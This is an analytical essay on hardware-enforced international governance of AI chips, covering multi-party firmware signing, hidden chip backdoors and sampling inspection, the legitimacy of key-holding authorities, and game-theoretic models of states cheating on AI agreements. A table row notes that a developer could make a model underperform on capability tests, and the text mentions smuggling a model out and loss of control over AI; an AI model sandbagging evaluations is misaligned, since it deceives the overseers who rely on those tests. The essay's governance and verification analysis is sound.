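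It's probably easier to make secret signatures useless than to prove that none exist. If a chip accepts only updates and extensions that are in the public log, a state can still sign in secret but can't use the result without revealing it. This gives some power to the observers who confirm the log. If the chip needed confirmation from all of them, any one could block a legitimate update, so requiring a majority from different blocs would be safer. A key holder could also claim that a thief had made an embarrassing signature, and the log couldn't show whether that was true.

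### Will the chip obey?

Suppose China has a veto over updates to a chip that an American company designed and a Taiwanese factory made. China can guard its own key and read the firmware, but a chip in Texas might still contain a hidden key, or a circuit that skips the signature check when it receives a secret number. Somebody could then use either one to update the chip without China's approval.

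A chip's stored keys are easiest to check if they are part of the circuit pattern. The factory prints the same pattern on every chip made from a given set of masks, so imaging a few chips under a microscope gives good evidence about the rest. If the factory instead writes the keys into each chip afterwards, any chip could hold different keys from the ones imaged. A chip can report a hash of its stored keys, but a chip rigged to hide different keys would report the expected hash.

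Inspectors can also test how a chip behaves by sending it updates with too few signatures, updates with the same signature repeated, or millions of random files. These tests would probably reveal a lowered signature threshold, but they wouldn't reveal a circuit triggered by one particular 128-bit number, since trying every possible number at a billion a second would take around 10<sup>22</sup> years.

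The signature check needs little computing power. Tolkachev's *Multi-Party Firmware Signing for Projects with Shared Release Authority* demonstrates it on a small general-purpose microcontroller, with the update stored on a memory card. A chip that loads updates this way must run the same copy of the file that it checked, because the owner could swap the file before the chip reads the card a second time.

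When someone asked what would stop approved firmware from overwriting the stored keys, Tolkachev conceded that nothing on that microcontroller would. A quorum makes it harder for one malicious engineer to get firmware approved, but once firmware is running, only separate hardware protection can block its access to the keys. A governed chip needs this protection more than his device did, because he could assume that the keyholders wanted the same thing.

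### Open designs, joint designs and duplicates

States could start with an existing security processor. This would be quick, but Aarne and Petrie warn that manufacturers often build such processors tightly into their other proprietary systems and design them to resist less capable attackers than a foreign intelligence service. Open-source projects are more promising. OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for security hardware, and seL4 is a small operating-system core whose developers have mathematically proved important properties of its code. Anyone can study an open design, but reviewers may miss a well-hidden weakness, and a factory may make a chip that differs from the design.

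Rival states could instead design the processor together from the start. Every engineer would have to explain each choice to colleagues from the other side, which would make it harder to slip in a weakness. Aarne and Petrie think this matters most for the secure enclosure. Engineers can often verify finished software or a logical circuit, but they have no comparable way to prove that an enclosure will resist a drill. Joint design would be slow, and the engineers would teach each other a lot about attacking hardware.

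If states can't work together that closely, each bloc could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification and put both beside the AI chip. The chip would act only when their outputs matched, and would lock if they differed. Nobody could then use a backdoor in the American processor to get an update past the Chinese one. Aarne and Petrie estimate that this might raise the extra cost of security from perhaps 5 per cent to 10 per cent.

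Duplication makes the rules harder to bypass but the chip easier to stop, just as requiring two holders to agree would. Either bloc could build its processor to give a different output on a secret command, which would lock every chip that received it. An accidental fault in either processor would have the same effect. The two sides also have to trust the circuit that compares the outputs, and the enclosure around it. The circuit can be very simple, so both sides could examine it closely. For the enclosure, Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one made by one bloc inside one made by the other.

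They also consider having each bloc build the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want to make them hard to open. They reject the same arrangement for guarantee processors, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the licence mechanism and use it to restrict its rival's chips.

### Watching the factory

A trusted design offers no protection if the factory makes a different one. Aarne and Petrie propose locking the equipment to the approved design, so that nobody could make a different one without permission from an international representative. Cameras and staff from each major bloc would monitor production. Another organisation would test the guarantee processors, assigning batches to laboratories at random.

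The finished devices would travel in packaging that reveals tampering. Inspectors would thoroughly test a random sample, perhaps one device in a thousand. They would try to break into the sampled devices to see whether the self-disabling mechanism worked, and would image some of the chips in detail. Outside security researchers could also get randomly chosen devices to attack.

The sample has to be unpredictable, or a cheating factory will prepare good chips for the inspectors. Rival states can arrange this without trusting each other. Each state picks a secret random number and publishes its hash. Once all the hashes are public, the states reveal their numbers, and the sum determines which serial numbers to inspect. As long as every state reveals its number, one honest state is enough to make the sample unpredictable.

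Customers would also receive randomly chosen chips. Suppose a factory makes a million chips, of which 1,000 are compromised, and the attacker buys a tenth of the million. It would receive only about 100 compromised chips. To get 1,000, it would need to compromise about 10,000, which inspectors would be much more likely to notice.

### What a random sample can catch

If inspectors sample each chip with probability p, the chance that they miss all n compromised chips is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, and the chance that they sample at least one is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If they sample one chip in a thousand and 1,000 chips are compromised, their chance of sampling at least one compromised chip is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63 per cent. Aarne and Petrie give the same formula and result, although their footnote mistakenly calls it the probability that none is sampled.

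They also say that such a batch would have a 63 per cent chance of "getting caught", which is true only if the tests always recognise a compromised chip. Tests could miss a hidden circuit, which may be a few dozen transistors among billions. If each examination had an independent one-in-ten chance of finding the flaw, the chance of catching the batch would fall to 1 − 0.9999<sup>1000</sup>, or 9.5 per cent.

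Even that may be too optimistic, because checking more chips with the same flaw doesn't give independent chances of finding it. If the microscope can't show the change in one chip, it won't show it in the next. The last column below assumes a one-in-ten chance that the tests can detect this kind of flaw, and that if they can, they detect it every time.

| Compromised chips | At least one is in the sample | Flaw found, independent tests | Flaw found, same blind spot |
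|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 63% | 10% |

If all the tests share a blind spot, testing more chips can never raise the chance of detection above 10 per cent. Inspectors would do better to send the chips they have to several laboratories that use different methods, including at least one in each rival bloc.

Larger samples do help when the tests are good. To have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of 1,000 compromised chips, inspectors would need to sample about three in every thousand chips in the production run. For a run of a million chips at $30,000 each, that means 3,000 chips worth $90 million. Detailed imaging usually destroys a chip, but losing the whole sample would cost only 0.3 per cent of the run's value.

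How much protection random inspection gives depends on what the attacker wants. Training a large model in secret would take thousands of compromised chips, and inspectors would have a good chance of sampling at least one of them. But Aarne and Petrie note that smuggling a powerful model out of the governed system might take only one compromised device. If inspectors sampled one device in a thousand, they would miss that device 99.9 per cent of the time.

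## Making decisions accountable across states

Suppose an authority has five keys. The United States, China, and the European Union each hold one, Japan and South Korea share one, and a council elected by all the other participating states holds the fifth. The first four holders sign a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> operations on training runs, but the council refuses. The cap still takes effect everywhere, without anyone stealing a key or tampering with a chip. A developer in Brazil has to obey it, although Brazil's representative on the council voted against it.

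A chip can confirm that the right keys signed the cap, but it can't determine whether the people who used the keys had any right to impose it. That depends on four things:

- Legal authority: the law gives the signers the power to make this kind of rule.
- State consent: the states that must apply the rule have agreed to it, or to a treaty that lets others make it.
- Fair procedure: the people affected can see the proposal, respond to it, learn the reasons and challenge the result.
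- Good results: the rule reduces a real danger at an acceptable cost.

A decision can have some of these without the others. A minister might sign the cap without the parliamentary vote that the country's constitution requires. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can use such a breach to escape a treaty only if the breach was obvious and the domestic rule fundamental, and even then the chip would still enforce the cap. Or all five holders might lawfully approve a cap after long consultation but set it too high to prevent anything.

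### Government by the people and for the people

*Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) distinguishes two reasons why people should accept government decisions they dislike. A decision has input legitimacy if it comes from the people's preferences, usually through elections. It has output legitimacy if it serves their common interest. Output legitimacy also requires safeguards against abuse, such as individual rights and independent courts.

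The cap has little input legitimacy in Brazil. Brazilians elect a government, but it has one vote among many on a council, and the other key holders outvoted that council. Input legitimacy isn't much stronger in China, where citizens can't vote out the government that holds the veto. The case for output legitimacy is better. If the cap prevents a disaster, Brazilians benefit as much as anyone, and few of their companies are likely to want such large training runs soon.

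Requiring more signatures would strengthen the claim that the key holders had consented, but Scharpf points out that seeking consensus may prevent any effective solution. Majority rule solves more problems, but he thinks it is justified only where the majority cares about the minority's welfare, which usually requires a shared identity that the United States and China lack.

He also describes a mismatch between the people who make a decision and the people it affects. When Germany's central bank set interest rates, it could raise unemployment in France, where nobody had voted for its policy. Similarly, without a cap on AI, an American company could train a model that caused a disaster in Brazil, and Brazilians would suffer from a choice they had no part in. This is a good argument for some international rule, but it doesn't show that these four key holders should write it.

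*Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) adds "throughput" legitimacy to input and output legitimacy. It depends on what happens between the people's input and the final result, and requires officials who answer for their decisions, public access to information, and consultation with organised groups. An update authority could improve throughput legitimacy more easily than the other two, because it can publish a firmware update and reply to objections but can't put the update to a global vote.

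### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) offers the most useful test. It defines legitimacy as the right to rule, which is different from people believing that an institution has that right. People subject to a legitimate institution have a reason to follow its rules, or at least not to obstruct them, even when they think a particular rule is mistaken.

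They reject three simpler tests. The consent of all states isn't enough, because a government that abuses its own citizens has no right to rule, so it can't pass that right on. The consent of democratic states isn't enough, because refusing, for example by staying out of the World Trade Organization (WTO), would often do a weak democracy too much harm. And global democracy isn't feasible, because no worldwide political community exists to support it.

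Their own standard combines several conditions, and an institution's claim gets stronger as it meets more of them. The cap would do unevenly:

- Ongoing consent of democratic states. Several democracies signed, and states could reaffirm the treaty every few years. But if manufacturers sold advanced chips only to members, Brazil's decision to join would hardly be voluntary.
- Minimal moral acceptability. The institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, which include physical security, freedom from slavery and subsistence. The cap passes easily.
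- Comparative benefit. No feasible alternative should do much better. If chips that only verify their use could prevent nearly as much harm, the case for an enforced cap would be weak.
- Integrity. The institution must do roughly what it claims to do. The cap would fail if the authority kept granting exemptions to American and Chinese developers.
- Openness to outside scrutiny. Outsiders must be able to get the information they need to judge the institution, and to argue that it should answer to different people.

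Buchanan and Keohane's example of poor integrity is the UN's Oil-for-Food Program, which let Iraq sell oil in the 1990s to pay for food imports. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's government and its associates, and officials at the UN failed to follow its own accountability rules.

The last condition matters because outsiders often can't check the others directly. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car. The buyer can reasonably assume the worst. They also warn that accountability to the wrong people can make an institution worse. The World Bank has long been accountable to its biggest donors, but that doesn't ensure it considers the people its projects affect. Similarly, every key holder might answer fully to its own government and still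 ignore Brazil's interests.

Their standard is too weak for governed chips for two reasons. Free expression isn't among the rights they list as least controversial, so a rule against models that criticise governments might meet their moral minimum. They also wrote mainly about institutions that can't physically force anyone to obey. After the WTO ruled against the European Union's ban on hormone-treated beef in 1998, the EU kept the ban and accepted retaliatory tariffs. The owner of a governed chip can't break the cap and pay a penalty. An authority that makes disobedience impossible should have to meet stricter standards, including providing a quick way to challenge its rules.

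### Does a quorum surrender sovereignty?

Sovereignty can mean control over the computing on a state's territory. It can also mean freedom from foreign coercion, such as threats to stop the state's chips unless it makes concessions, or the capacity to make commitments that bind the state later. In 1921 Germany stopped a British steamship, the *Wimbledon*, from carrying munitions through the Kiel Canal to Poland, although the Treaty of Versailles required it to keep the canal open. An international court ruled against Germany two years later and called the right to make such agreements an attribute of sovereignty. But Germany had signed the treaty after losing a war, and a state may have little real choice even when it legally consents.

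The cap reduces states' control over their own territory. It would stop a large training run in São Paulo, and Brazil's Congress could not repeal it. Nor could the American Congress, because the United States' veto only lets it block new rules, not remove existing ones. With an ordinary treaty, a parliament can decide to break the agreement and accept the consequences. No state can suddenly do this with signed rulesets, which Aarne and Petrie consider an important advantage. But people who think each new parliament should be free to change its predecessor's policies will consider it a serious loss.

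Supporters of a quorum can reply that most states have little control to surrender. According to Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, the United States and China host 49 public cloud regions with AI-capable chips, and the rest of the world has 52. Even if prices fall, a country that rents access still depends on a foreign provider to handle its data. A state that buys NVIDIA's chips has no vote on their firmware. A quorum would give it at least a share of a vote and prevent the leading states from later rewriting the rules alone. Buchanan and Keohane similarly argue that powerful states generally threaten weak ones less inside an institution than outside it.

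A cap might also protect states from coercion by a rival with much more advanced AI. Aarne and Petrie discuss "sovereignty guarantees", in which a state would assure others that its AI development won't threaten their security, for instance by undermining their nuclear deterrents. They consider such guarantees speculative and very hard to verify over the long term.

A chip governed by a quorum protects a state from coercion better than a chip that needs an American operating licence, but less well than an ordinary chip that nobody can stop remotely. Most buyers outside China can still get ordinary chips, so the argument that a quorum increases their sovereignty is strong only if control by one government is the likely alternative.

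### The 2016 transfer of internet naming

The internet's naming system is an example of a government giving up control of a shared technical system. American control rested on two agreements, according to the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. ICANN performed the naming and numbering functions known as IANA under a contract with the NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department. Verisign maintained the root zone, the master list of top-level domains, under a separate agreement. Verisign needed the NTIA's authorisation for every change to the list.

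A delay in even a routine approval could do harm. In March 2016 the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats published a statement about a country that wanted to add servers to keep its domain working during an attack. Because of delays in the approval procedure, people couldn't reach the domain for days.

The NTIA announced in March 2014 that it would hand over its role. The Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* explains that ICANN had to gather proposals from the companies, engineers, users and governments with an interest in the internet. The NTIA ruled out any plan that would replace it with another government or an intergovernmental body. GAO's *Internet Management* (2015) advised the NTIA to use a structured method for evaluating the proposal, and the NTIA agreed. An update authority should also use a structured method, since a government that chooses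 its criteria after seeing a plan can choose ones the plan meets.

Critics in the United States thought the government was giving away something valuable. The Heritage Foundation's *ICANN Transition Proposal* urged caution about ending the country's historical role in overseeing the system. Four states sued, arguing among other things that the government was disposing of public property without Congress's approval. The GAO had already concluded that neither the naming system nor the root zone file was likely to be government property, according to the Benton Institute's *Property Implications of Proposed Transition of U.S. Government Oversight*. A federal court in Galveston refused to block the transfer, as Strickling announced in *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract* (2016).

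The contract expired on 1 October 2016. On 20 October the agency stopped requiring Verisign to seek authorisation for changes (NTIA, 2016). An ICANN affiliate called Public Technical Identifiers now performs the functions (Digital Watch, *IANA stewardship transition*, 2016).

New bylaws gave outsiders power over ICANN's board by creating the Empowered Community, which consists of five groups representing address registries, managers of country domains, organisations concerned with other domains, individual users, and governments. The community can reject ICANN's budget, remove single directors and veto changes to the most important bylaws. It can also dismiss the whole board if four groups agree and no more than one objects. Governments are only one of the five groups, whereas they would hold most of the keys in most plans for governed chips.

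The bylaws also strengthened an independent panel that decides whether ICANN has broken its own rules. The panel's decisions are binding, but cases can be slow. In November 2018 the company Afilias challenged how ICANN had handled the auction of the .web domain. The panel ruled in May 2021 that ICANN had violated its bylaws, and sent the main question back to ICANN's board.

The US government gave up its special role, but ICANN remained a Californian corporation, subject to American courts and sanctions. The Commerce Department also kept an agreement with Verisign that limits the price of .com names. In April 2020 California's attorney general urged ICANN to block the sale of the organisation that runs .org to a private equity firm, and warned that his office might act. ICANN refused consent 15 days later, but it had faced many other objections, so nobody can say how much his letter mattered.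 An update authority incorporated in California would face similar pressure, whichever governments held its keys.

The transfer is weak evidence of whether the United States would share control of AI chips, because the country gave up little in it. Lawrence Strickling, who headed the NTIA, told Congress that the contract covered only technical tasks and gave the agency no authority over ICANN's daily operations. A key that can stop a rival's data centres is far more valuable than that contract was.

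ICANN keeps a list consistent, and adding a name for one country takes nothing from another. A chip authority would ration a strategic resource, so any cap it set on training would help some states and hurt others. Network operators can also stop using ICANN's list without replacing their hardware, while a chip owner can't choose a different authority. After Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to disable Russia's domains, and ICANN refused, saying it had to stay neutral. An authority created to restrict dangerous computing can't avoid political decisions in that way.

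### A decision procedure

The authority's procedure has to let outsiders challenge a rule before chips enforce it. For the cap on training runs, it could have eight steps:

| Step | How it would work for the cap | Cost in speed or secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty mandate | The treaty allows limits on computing only to prevent serious threats to international security | Years of negotiation, and new talks if an unforeseen danger falls outside the mandate |
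| Published proposal and evidence | The authority publishes the exact limit, the code and the reasons for it | Developers can rush to start large runs, and some evidence may reveal secrets |
| Technical review | Engineers from several blocs check within 30 days that the code does only what the proposal describes | A month, during which more people learn about any flaw |
| Consultation | States and users without keys have 45 days to respond, and the holders must answer their main objections | Another two weeks after the review, and users may have to reveal their plans |
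| Recorded reasons and votes | By day 60, each holder publishes its vote and explains it | Up to 15 days, and less room for private compromise |
| Independent appeal | A panel decides whether the authority kept to its mandate and procedure | Months for a full case, and judges need access to secrets |
| Compensation | Owners can claim for a wrongful shutdown | Little delay, but owners must disclose what their chips were doing |
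| Periodic renewal | The holders vote on the cap again after two years, using new evidence | Repeated negotiations and uncertainty for developers |

The review and the consultation begin on the same day, so an ordinary rule takes about two months. The emergency restriction described earlier lasts only 30 days and would lapse halfway through. Four holders could cover the remaining time by signing an interim cap while the consultation continued. American agencies sometimes issue urgent rules this way and invite comments afterwards, but these "interim" rules can stay in force for years. The chip should therefore remove an interim cap after 60 days unless the holders have completed the procedure.

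A comment period achieves little if it leaves no time to change the proposal. During the ICANN transition, according to Domain Mondo (2016), comments on the new affiliate's bylaws closed on 11 August, and ICANN planned to post the final version a week later. A week is hardly enough time to do more than correct the wording. Large AI companies will also send the longest and best-prepared comments, so the authority could fund technical advisers for smaller states and public-interest groups, as some domestic regulators do.

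Buchanan and Keohane would require public reasons for controversial decisions, but they acknowledge that negotiators who know their own citizens are watching may take extreme positions and risk a breakdown. The key holders could therefore bargain in private, as long as they publish the final text, the votes and the reasons before they sign.

Renewal matters because a fixed threshold catches more developers over time, as Ball warned. Ansari cites an estimate that the computing used for frontier training has doubled roughly every six months, or 16-fold in two years. But if renewal needs four signatures, any two holders can end the cap by refusing to sign, even if the danger has grown. A rule against catastrophic risks would be safer if it required a new review and a public vote every two years but kept the cap in place until four holders agreed to change it.

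### Appeals and compensation

An appeal panel could examine whether the cap falls within the treaty, whether the authority followed the procedure, and whether the evidence supports its reasons. The panel shouldn't decide what level of risk is acceptable, because that would give a few judges a policy choice the states reserved for themselves. Each bloc could nominate judges, and a lottery could decide who hears each case. States without keys and individual chip owners should be able to appeal.

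If the panel rejects a general rule, chips keep enforcing it until the key holders sign a replacement, and a holder that likes the rule might refuse. The treaty could require the holders to sign a correction within 30 days and impose trade penalties on those that refuse. Giving the panel its own power to suspend rules would be quicker, but a captured panel could let a developer finish a dangerous training run.

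Wrongly shutting down one owner's chips is easier to reverse. Suppose an authority refuses to renew the licences of a newspaper's data centre because it has mistaken the newspaper for a smuggler. The panel could have a key that signs only 14-day licences for the chips named in the appeal. The newspaper could then use its computers again while the judges heard the case. A smuggler who deceived the panel could also gain two weeks of computing, so the key shouldn't be able to license training runs near the cap.

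A levy on chips could fund compensation for wrongly shutting down a single data centre, but not for wrongly shutting down every chip. If a data centre rents out 10,000 chips at $3 an hour each, a ten-day shutdown costs it $7.2 million in revenue. A levy of $30 on each of a million chips would raise $30 million, enough for four such cases. Stopping all million chips for ten days would cost $720 million, so the states responsible would have to pay most of the compensation themselves. Making them liable would discourage careless shutdowns, but it might also discourage them from stopping something dangerous on incomplete evidence. They shouldn't owe anything for a lawful cap that only reduces a company's profits.

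Holders that block a licence have to identify themselves so that the owner knows whom to sue. The treaty could require each holder to give a written reason within three days of refusing, and make the holder liable if it gives none.

### Evidence that nobody may see

Some evidence for a rule would be secret, because publishing it in full could get someone killed. For example, an intelligence service might learn of a hidden training run from a spy, or a laboratory might find that a model can help design a biological weapon.

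The UN's sanctions list shows what can happen when people can't answer secret evidence. In 2001 a Security Council committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda, which obliged states to freeze his assets. Nobody gave him the evidence. In 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled the EU's measure against him because he had been unable to defend himself. In 2009 the Council created an independent ombudsperson to review such cases. From 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name took effect unless the committee unanimously disagreed or a member took the case to the full Council. Kadi came off the list in 2012.

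Some British courts use special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see secret evidence and argue for the person barred from seeing it. Once they have seen the evidence, they usually can't discuss it with that person, so they may not learn of an innocent explanation. A special advocate could still help a chip owner whose own government has refused a licence. The system would work less well between rivals, because neither the United States nor China would reveal its sources to an advocate from the other country.

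States can often share a test for a technical danger without sharing the intelligence that led to it. If an American laboratory claims that models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations can find serious flaws in power-grid software, Chinese and European laboratories could run the same test on their own models. The public account of the test would describe the method and results but omit the flaws.

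Evidence that only one state can check should justify at most a temporary restriction. In 2003 the American Secretary of State confidently presented intelligence about Iraq's weapons to the Security Council, and much of it turned out to be wrong. But a time limit would also end restrictions based on true warnings whose source a state can never reveal.

### Can a court order a signature?

In February 2016 an American magistrate ordered Apple to write and sign firmware that would help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The firmware would have removed the phone's protections against guessing the passcode, and Apple had to sign it because the phone runs only firmware that Apple has signed. Apple contested the order, and the FBI dropped the case six weeks later after finding another way in. A magistrate in New York rejected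 a similar request, and no higher court settled whether a company can be forced to sign firmware.

A company or trustee that holds an update key would face the same kind of order from its home courts. A government that holds one might face such an order from its own courts but generally not from a foreign court, because states have immunity for their official acts. The International Court of Justice can rule against a state that has accepted its jurisdiction, but it can't make the state sign an update. After the court ruled in 1986 that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua, the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance.

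A treaty could give an international agency immunity, which would protect its key from the courts of its host country. But immunity leaves victims without a remedy. In 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that relatives of people murdered at Srebrenica, a Bosnian town that UN peacekeepers had failed to protect, couldn't sue the United Nations. An agency with a key should get immunity only if it accepts an appeal panel that can order it to pay compensation.

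The treaty should also treat court orders about updates and licences differently. It could allow a national court to order its government not to sign an update, for example because the new rule violated the constitution. The old rules would then normally stay in place. An order to sign an update is more dangerous, because a government with obedient judges could present its wishes as a legal duty. For licences, however, an order to sign is useful because it can restart the chips of an owner who was wrongly cut off. If a licence needs two signatures, the court can order only one of them, and the owner still has to persuade a second state or the appeal panel.

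## Whether states would join and remain

These procedures will matter only if the United States and China, which have most of the world's AI chips, both join the authority and stay in it, and nobody can force either of them to do so.

The United States would give up a valuable power by sharing the keys, because it already has authority over the company that signs the firmware for most advanced chips. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the costs of the treaty they propose. But American control doesn't reach the chips that China makes for itself. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. So if the United States wants to slow AI down,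 it needs China to slow down too, and China is unlikely to accept limits that the United States can rewrite. The United States has much less reason to share its keys if it doesn't want to slow down.

China would gain a veto over rules for chips that now run on firmware signed by an American company. In return it would have to put guarantee processors in its own chips, let foreigners inspect them and give up any hope of overtaking the United States in secret. It would also worry that American promises might not last. The political scientist James Fearon described this in 1995 as a commitment problem, in which a state that expects to become much stronger can't easily convince others that it will keep its word afterwards. Holding a key would help, because the United States couldn't later change the rules without China's agreement. But the United States could still pull further ahead within the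 rules.

### Balance of power or sovereignty

Aarne and Petrie discuss two kinds of assurance states might offer each other. A balance-of-power guarantee would keep any one state from getting too far ahead in AI. A sovereignty guarantee would let the leading state get further ahead, but that state would promise not to use its AI to threaten other states' security.

There are several ways to preserve a balance of power, and states could combine them:

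| Guarantee | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training | Chips limit the computation, data or model size | Better algorithms get more out of the same inputs |
| Cap on total computing | States track chip supplies and limit each country's data centres | States must agree on how much each may have |
| Cap on ability | No state may develop models that score too highly on agreed tests | A developer could make a model underperform on the tests |
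| Shared models | Other states run the leader's models on governed chips, without being able to copy them | Chips could hardly enforce this without a trusted go-between |
| Mutual veto | Each bloc can stop the others' chips, or only training runs that push the frontier | A bloc could use the veto for extortion |
| Joint project | All frontier development takes place in one international project | Leading states would have to give up their own projects |

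A cap on training is one of the easier guarantees to put into firmware, but it wouldn't fully preserve the balance between states. A state with more chips could run more AI systems that do AI research, and so improve its algorithms faster than its rivals. Sharing models would help reduce this advantage. Other states could use the models in complete privacy, the leading state could charge a market price, and nobody could take the models back later.

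A sovereignty guarantee might be a promise not to develop technology that would undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar promise in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. The United States gave six months' notice in December 2001 and left the treaty in 2002. Advanced AI could also produce weapons that nobody can list in advance, and Aarne and Petrie think ruling these out would mean monitoring a state's entire research system. Another version of the guarantee would prohibit all powerful offensive weapons. For example, a military drone might run a model that its makers had verifiably trained to refuse attacks. Aarne and Petrie call this one of the most speculative ideas in their report.

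The leader would much prefer a sovereignty guarantee to a balance of power, since the guarantee would let it keep most of the benefits of its lead. A lagging state has good reason to refuse, because by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared, it would be too far behind in technology and wealth to do much to enforce the promise. It would do better to demand a balance of power now, while it still has some military and economic strength to use as leverage.

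Shared keys suit the lagging state's preference better because a quorum can protect a numerical cap, but signing firmware updates can't show that a laboratory isn't working on missile defence.

### When cheating pays

A state that has joined might still cheat. Aarne and Petrie model the decision as a game between two major powers, each of which can keep to the agreement or secretly break it. Once one is caught, the other abandons the agreement too, and they race until one of them wins or the race ends in disaster. The model has four quantities:

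- **U(C)** is the value to a state of continued cooperation, which preserves the current balance of power and avoids the main risks. It is set at 1.
- **U(W)** is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe, compared with cooperation. If U(W) is 2, winning is worth twice as much as cooperating.
- **P(doom)** is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a major war or the loss of control over AI.
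- **P(W|D)** is the chance that the state that breaks the agreement first goes on to win, provided there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. The expected value of cheating is therefore the value of winning, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe and the chance of winning. Cooperation is stable when this is less than the 1 that a state gets by cooperating:

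U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

Aarne and Petrie take U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1 as reasonable values. Cheating is then worth 1.35 × P(W|D), so a state should cooperate unless its chance of winning is above 1 ÷ 1.35, or 0.74. If U(W) is 2, the limit falls to 1 ÷ 1.8, or 0.56. Some other combinations give these limits:

| Value of winning, U(W) | P(doom) = 0.05 | P(doom) = 0.1 | P(doom) = 0.3 |
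|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

A limit below 0.5 means that a state would start a race even with no head start. Every limit in the bottom row is below 0.5, so the result depends heavily on how much governments want to win. Aarne and Petrie set U(W) at 1.5 as a compromise. A state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their amount might set it anywhere from 2 to 10, while one that mainly wanted to keep what it had would set it near 1.

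Aarne and Petrie base their figure for P(doom) partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of the probability of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5 per cent. They raise it to 10 per cent because a race would be more dangerous than the future in general, and because a war would also count as doom. This may be a fair estimate of the danger, but the decision depends on what presidents and their advisers believe.

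The paper also gives the wrong threshold for very high risks. According to the paper, cooperation is stable whatever the cheat's chance of winning if P(doom) is above 1/U(W), but its own inequality gives 1 − 1/U(W). If winning is worth 3, the risk would have to be above 67 per cent, not 33 per cent. At a risk of 40 per cent, a state would still gain by cheating if its chance of winning were above 56 per cent.

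### Testing the assumptions

It is unrealistic to treat losing the race as no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If losing is worth 0.5, half as much as cooperating, then with U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1, the limit on the cheat's chance of winning falls from 0.74 to 0.61. If losing is worth 0.75, the limit is 0.48, which is below even odds, so the agreement collapses even if cheating gives no advantage. A state that thinks a rival's dominance would be tolerable has less to fear from a race.

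The model also treats the risk of catastrophe as fixed, but a state with a long lead could use some of it to work on safety. Suppose a state that cheats has a 90 per cent chance of winning, winning is worth 1.5, and the race carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe. Cheating is then worth 0.945, so the state should cooperate. If its lead lets it reduce the risk to 10 per cent, cheating is worth 1.215 and becomes the better choice.

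Suspicion can also make a state cheat when it would prefer to cooperate. Suppose that a state that cheats first has a 70 per cent chance of winning, that two states that cheat at the same time have equal chances, and that U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) 0.1 as before. The values for each state are then:

| | The rival keeps the agreement | The rival is secretly cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the agreement | 1 | 0.405 |
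| Cheat | 0.945 | 0.675 |

A state should cooperate if it is sure its rival is honest, but it should cheat if it thinks there is more than a 17 per cent chance that the rival is already cheating. If faster detection reduced the first cheater's chance of winning to 60 per cent, that threshold would rise to 58 per cent. Good verification therefore reduces both the temptation to cheat and the fear of being the only one complying.

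States are harder to bring into an agreement than to keep in it if one starts well ahead. Suppose the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning a race, winning is worth 2, and P(doom) is 0.1. Racing is then worth 1.44 to the leader and 0.36 to the laggard, so the leader would refuse an equal agreement worth 1 to each. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could offer concessions. If these only transferred value to the leader, both states would do better under an agreement worth 1.5 to the leader and 0.5 to the laggard than by racing.

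This bargain is possible only if the two sides roughly agree on who would win a race. If the laggard puts its own chance at 40 per cent instead of 20, it expects 0.72 from a race. Together the two sides then want 2.16, but the agreement is worth only 2. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, describes a similar situation in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He says the United States has an advantage, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

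Racing would be less attractive if more than two states took part, since three with equal chances would each win only a third of the time. But each new member of the agreement could cheat. If each of five members had an independent 5 per cent chance of cheating in a given year, the chance that at least one cheated would be 23 per cent. A developer outside the agreement could also catch up while every member obeyed it.

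### Leaving at once or staying bound

States that catch another state cheating on a verification agreement can abandon the rules the same day. A signed ruleset delays that response, so a state that has found a way around the rules keeps its advantage until its rivals can also free their chips from the rules.

Suppose that each month of head start adds five percentage points to an even chance of winning, and that the others catch a cheat after one month. Under a verification agreement, they can respond immediately, so the cheat has a 55 per cent chance of winning. If they need another five months to free their own chips from a ruleset, the cheat's chance rises to 80 per cent. Aarne and Petrie's limit for a stable agreement is 74 per cent, so only the verification agreement is stable. The monthly figure is invented, but the example shows why Aarne and Petrie think a verification agreement would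 probably be more stable, provided it reduced the danger enough while everyone obeyed.

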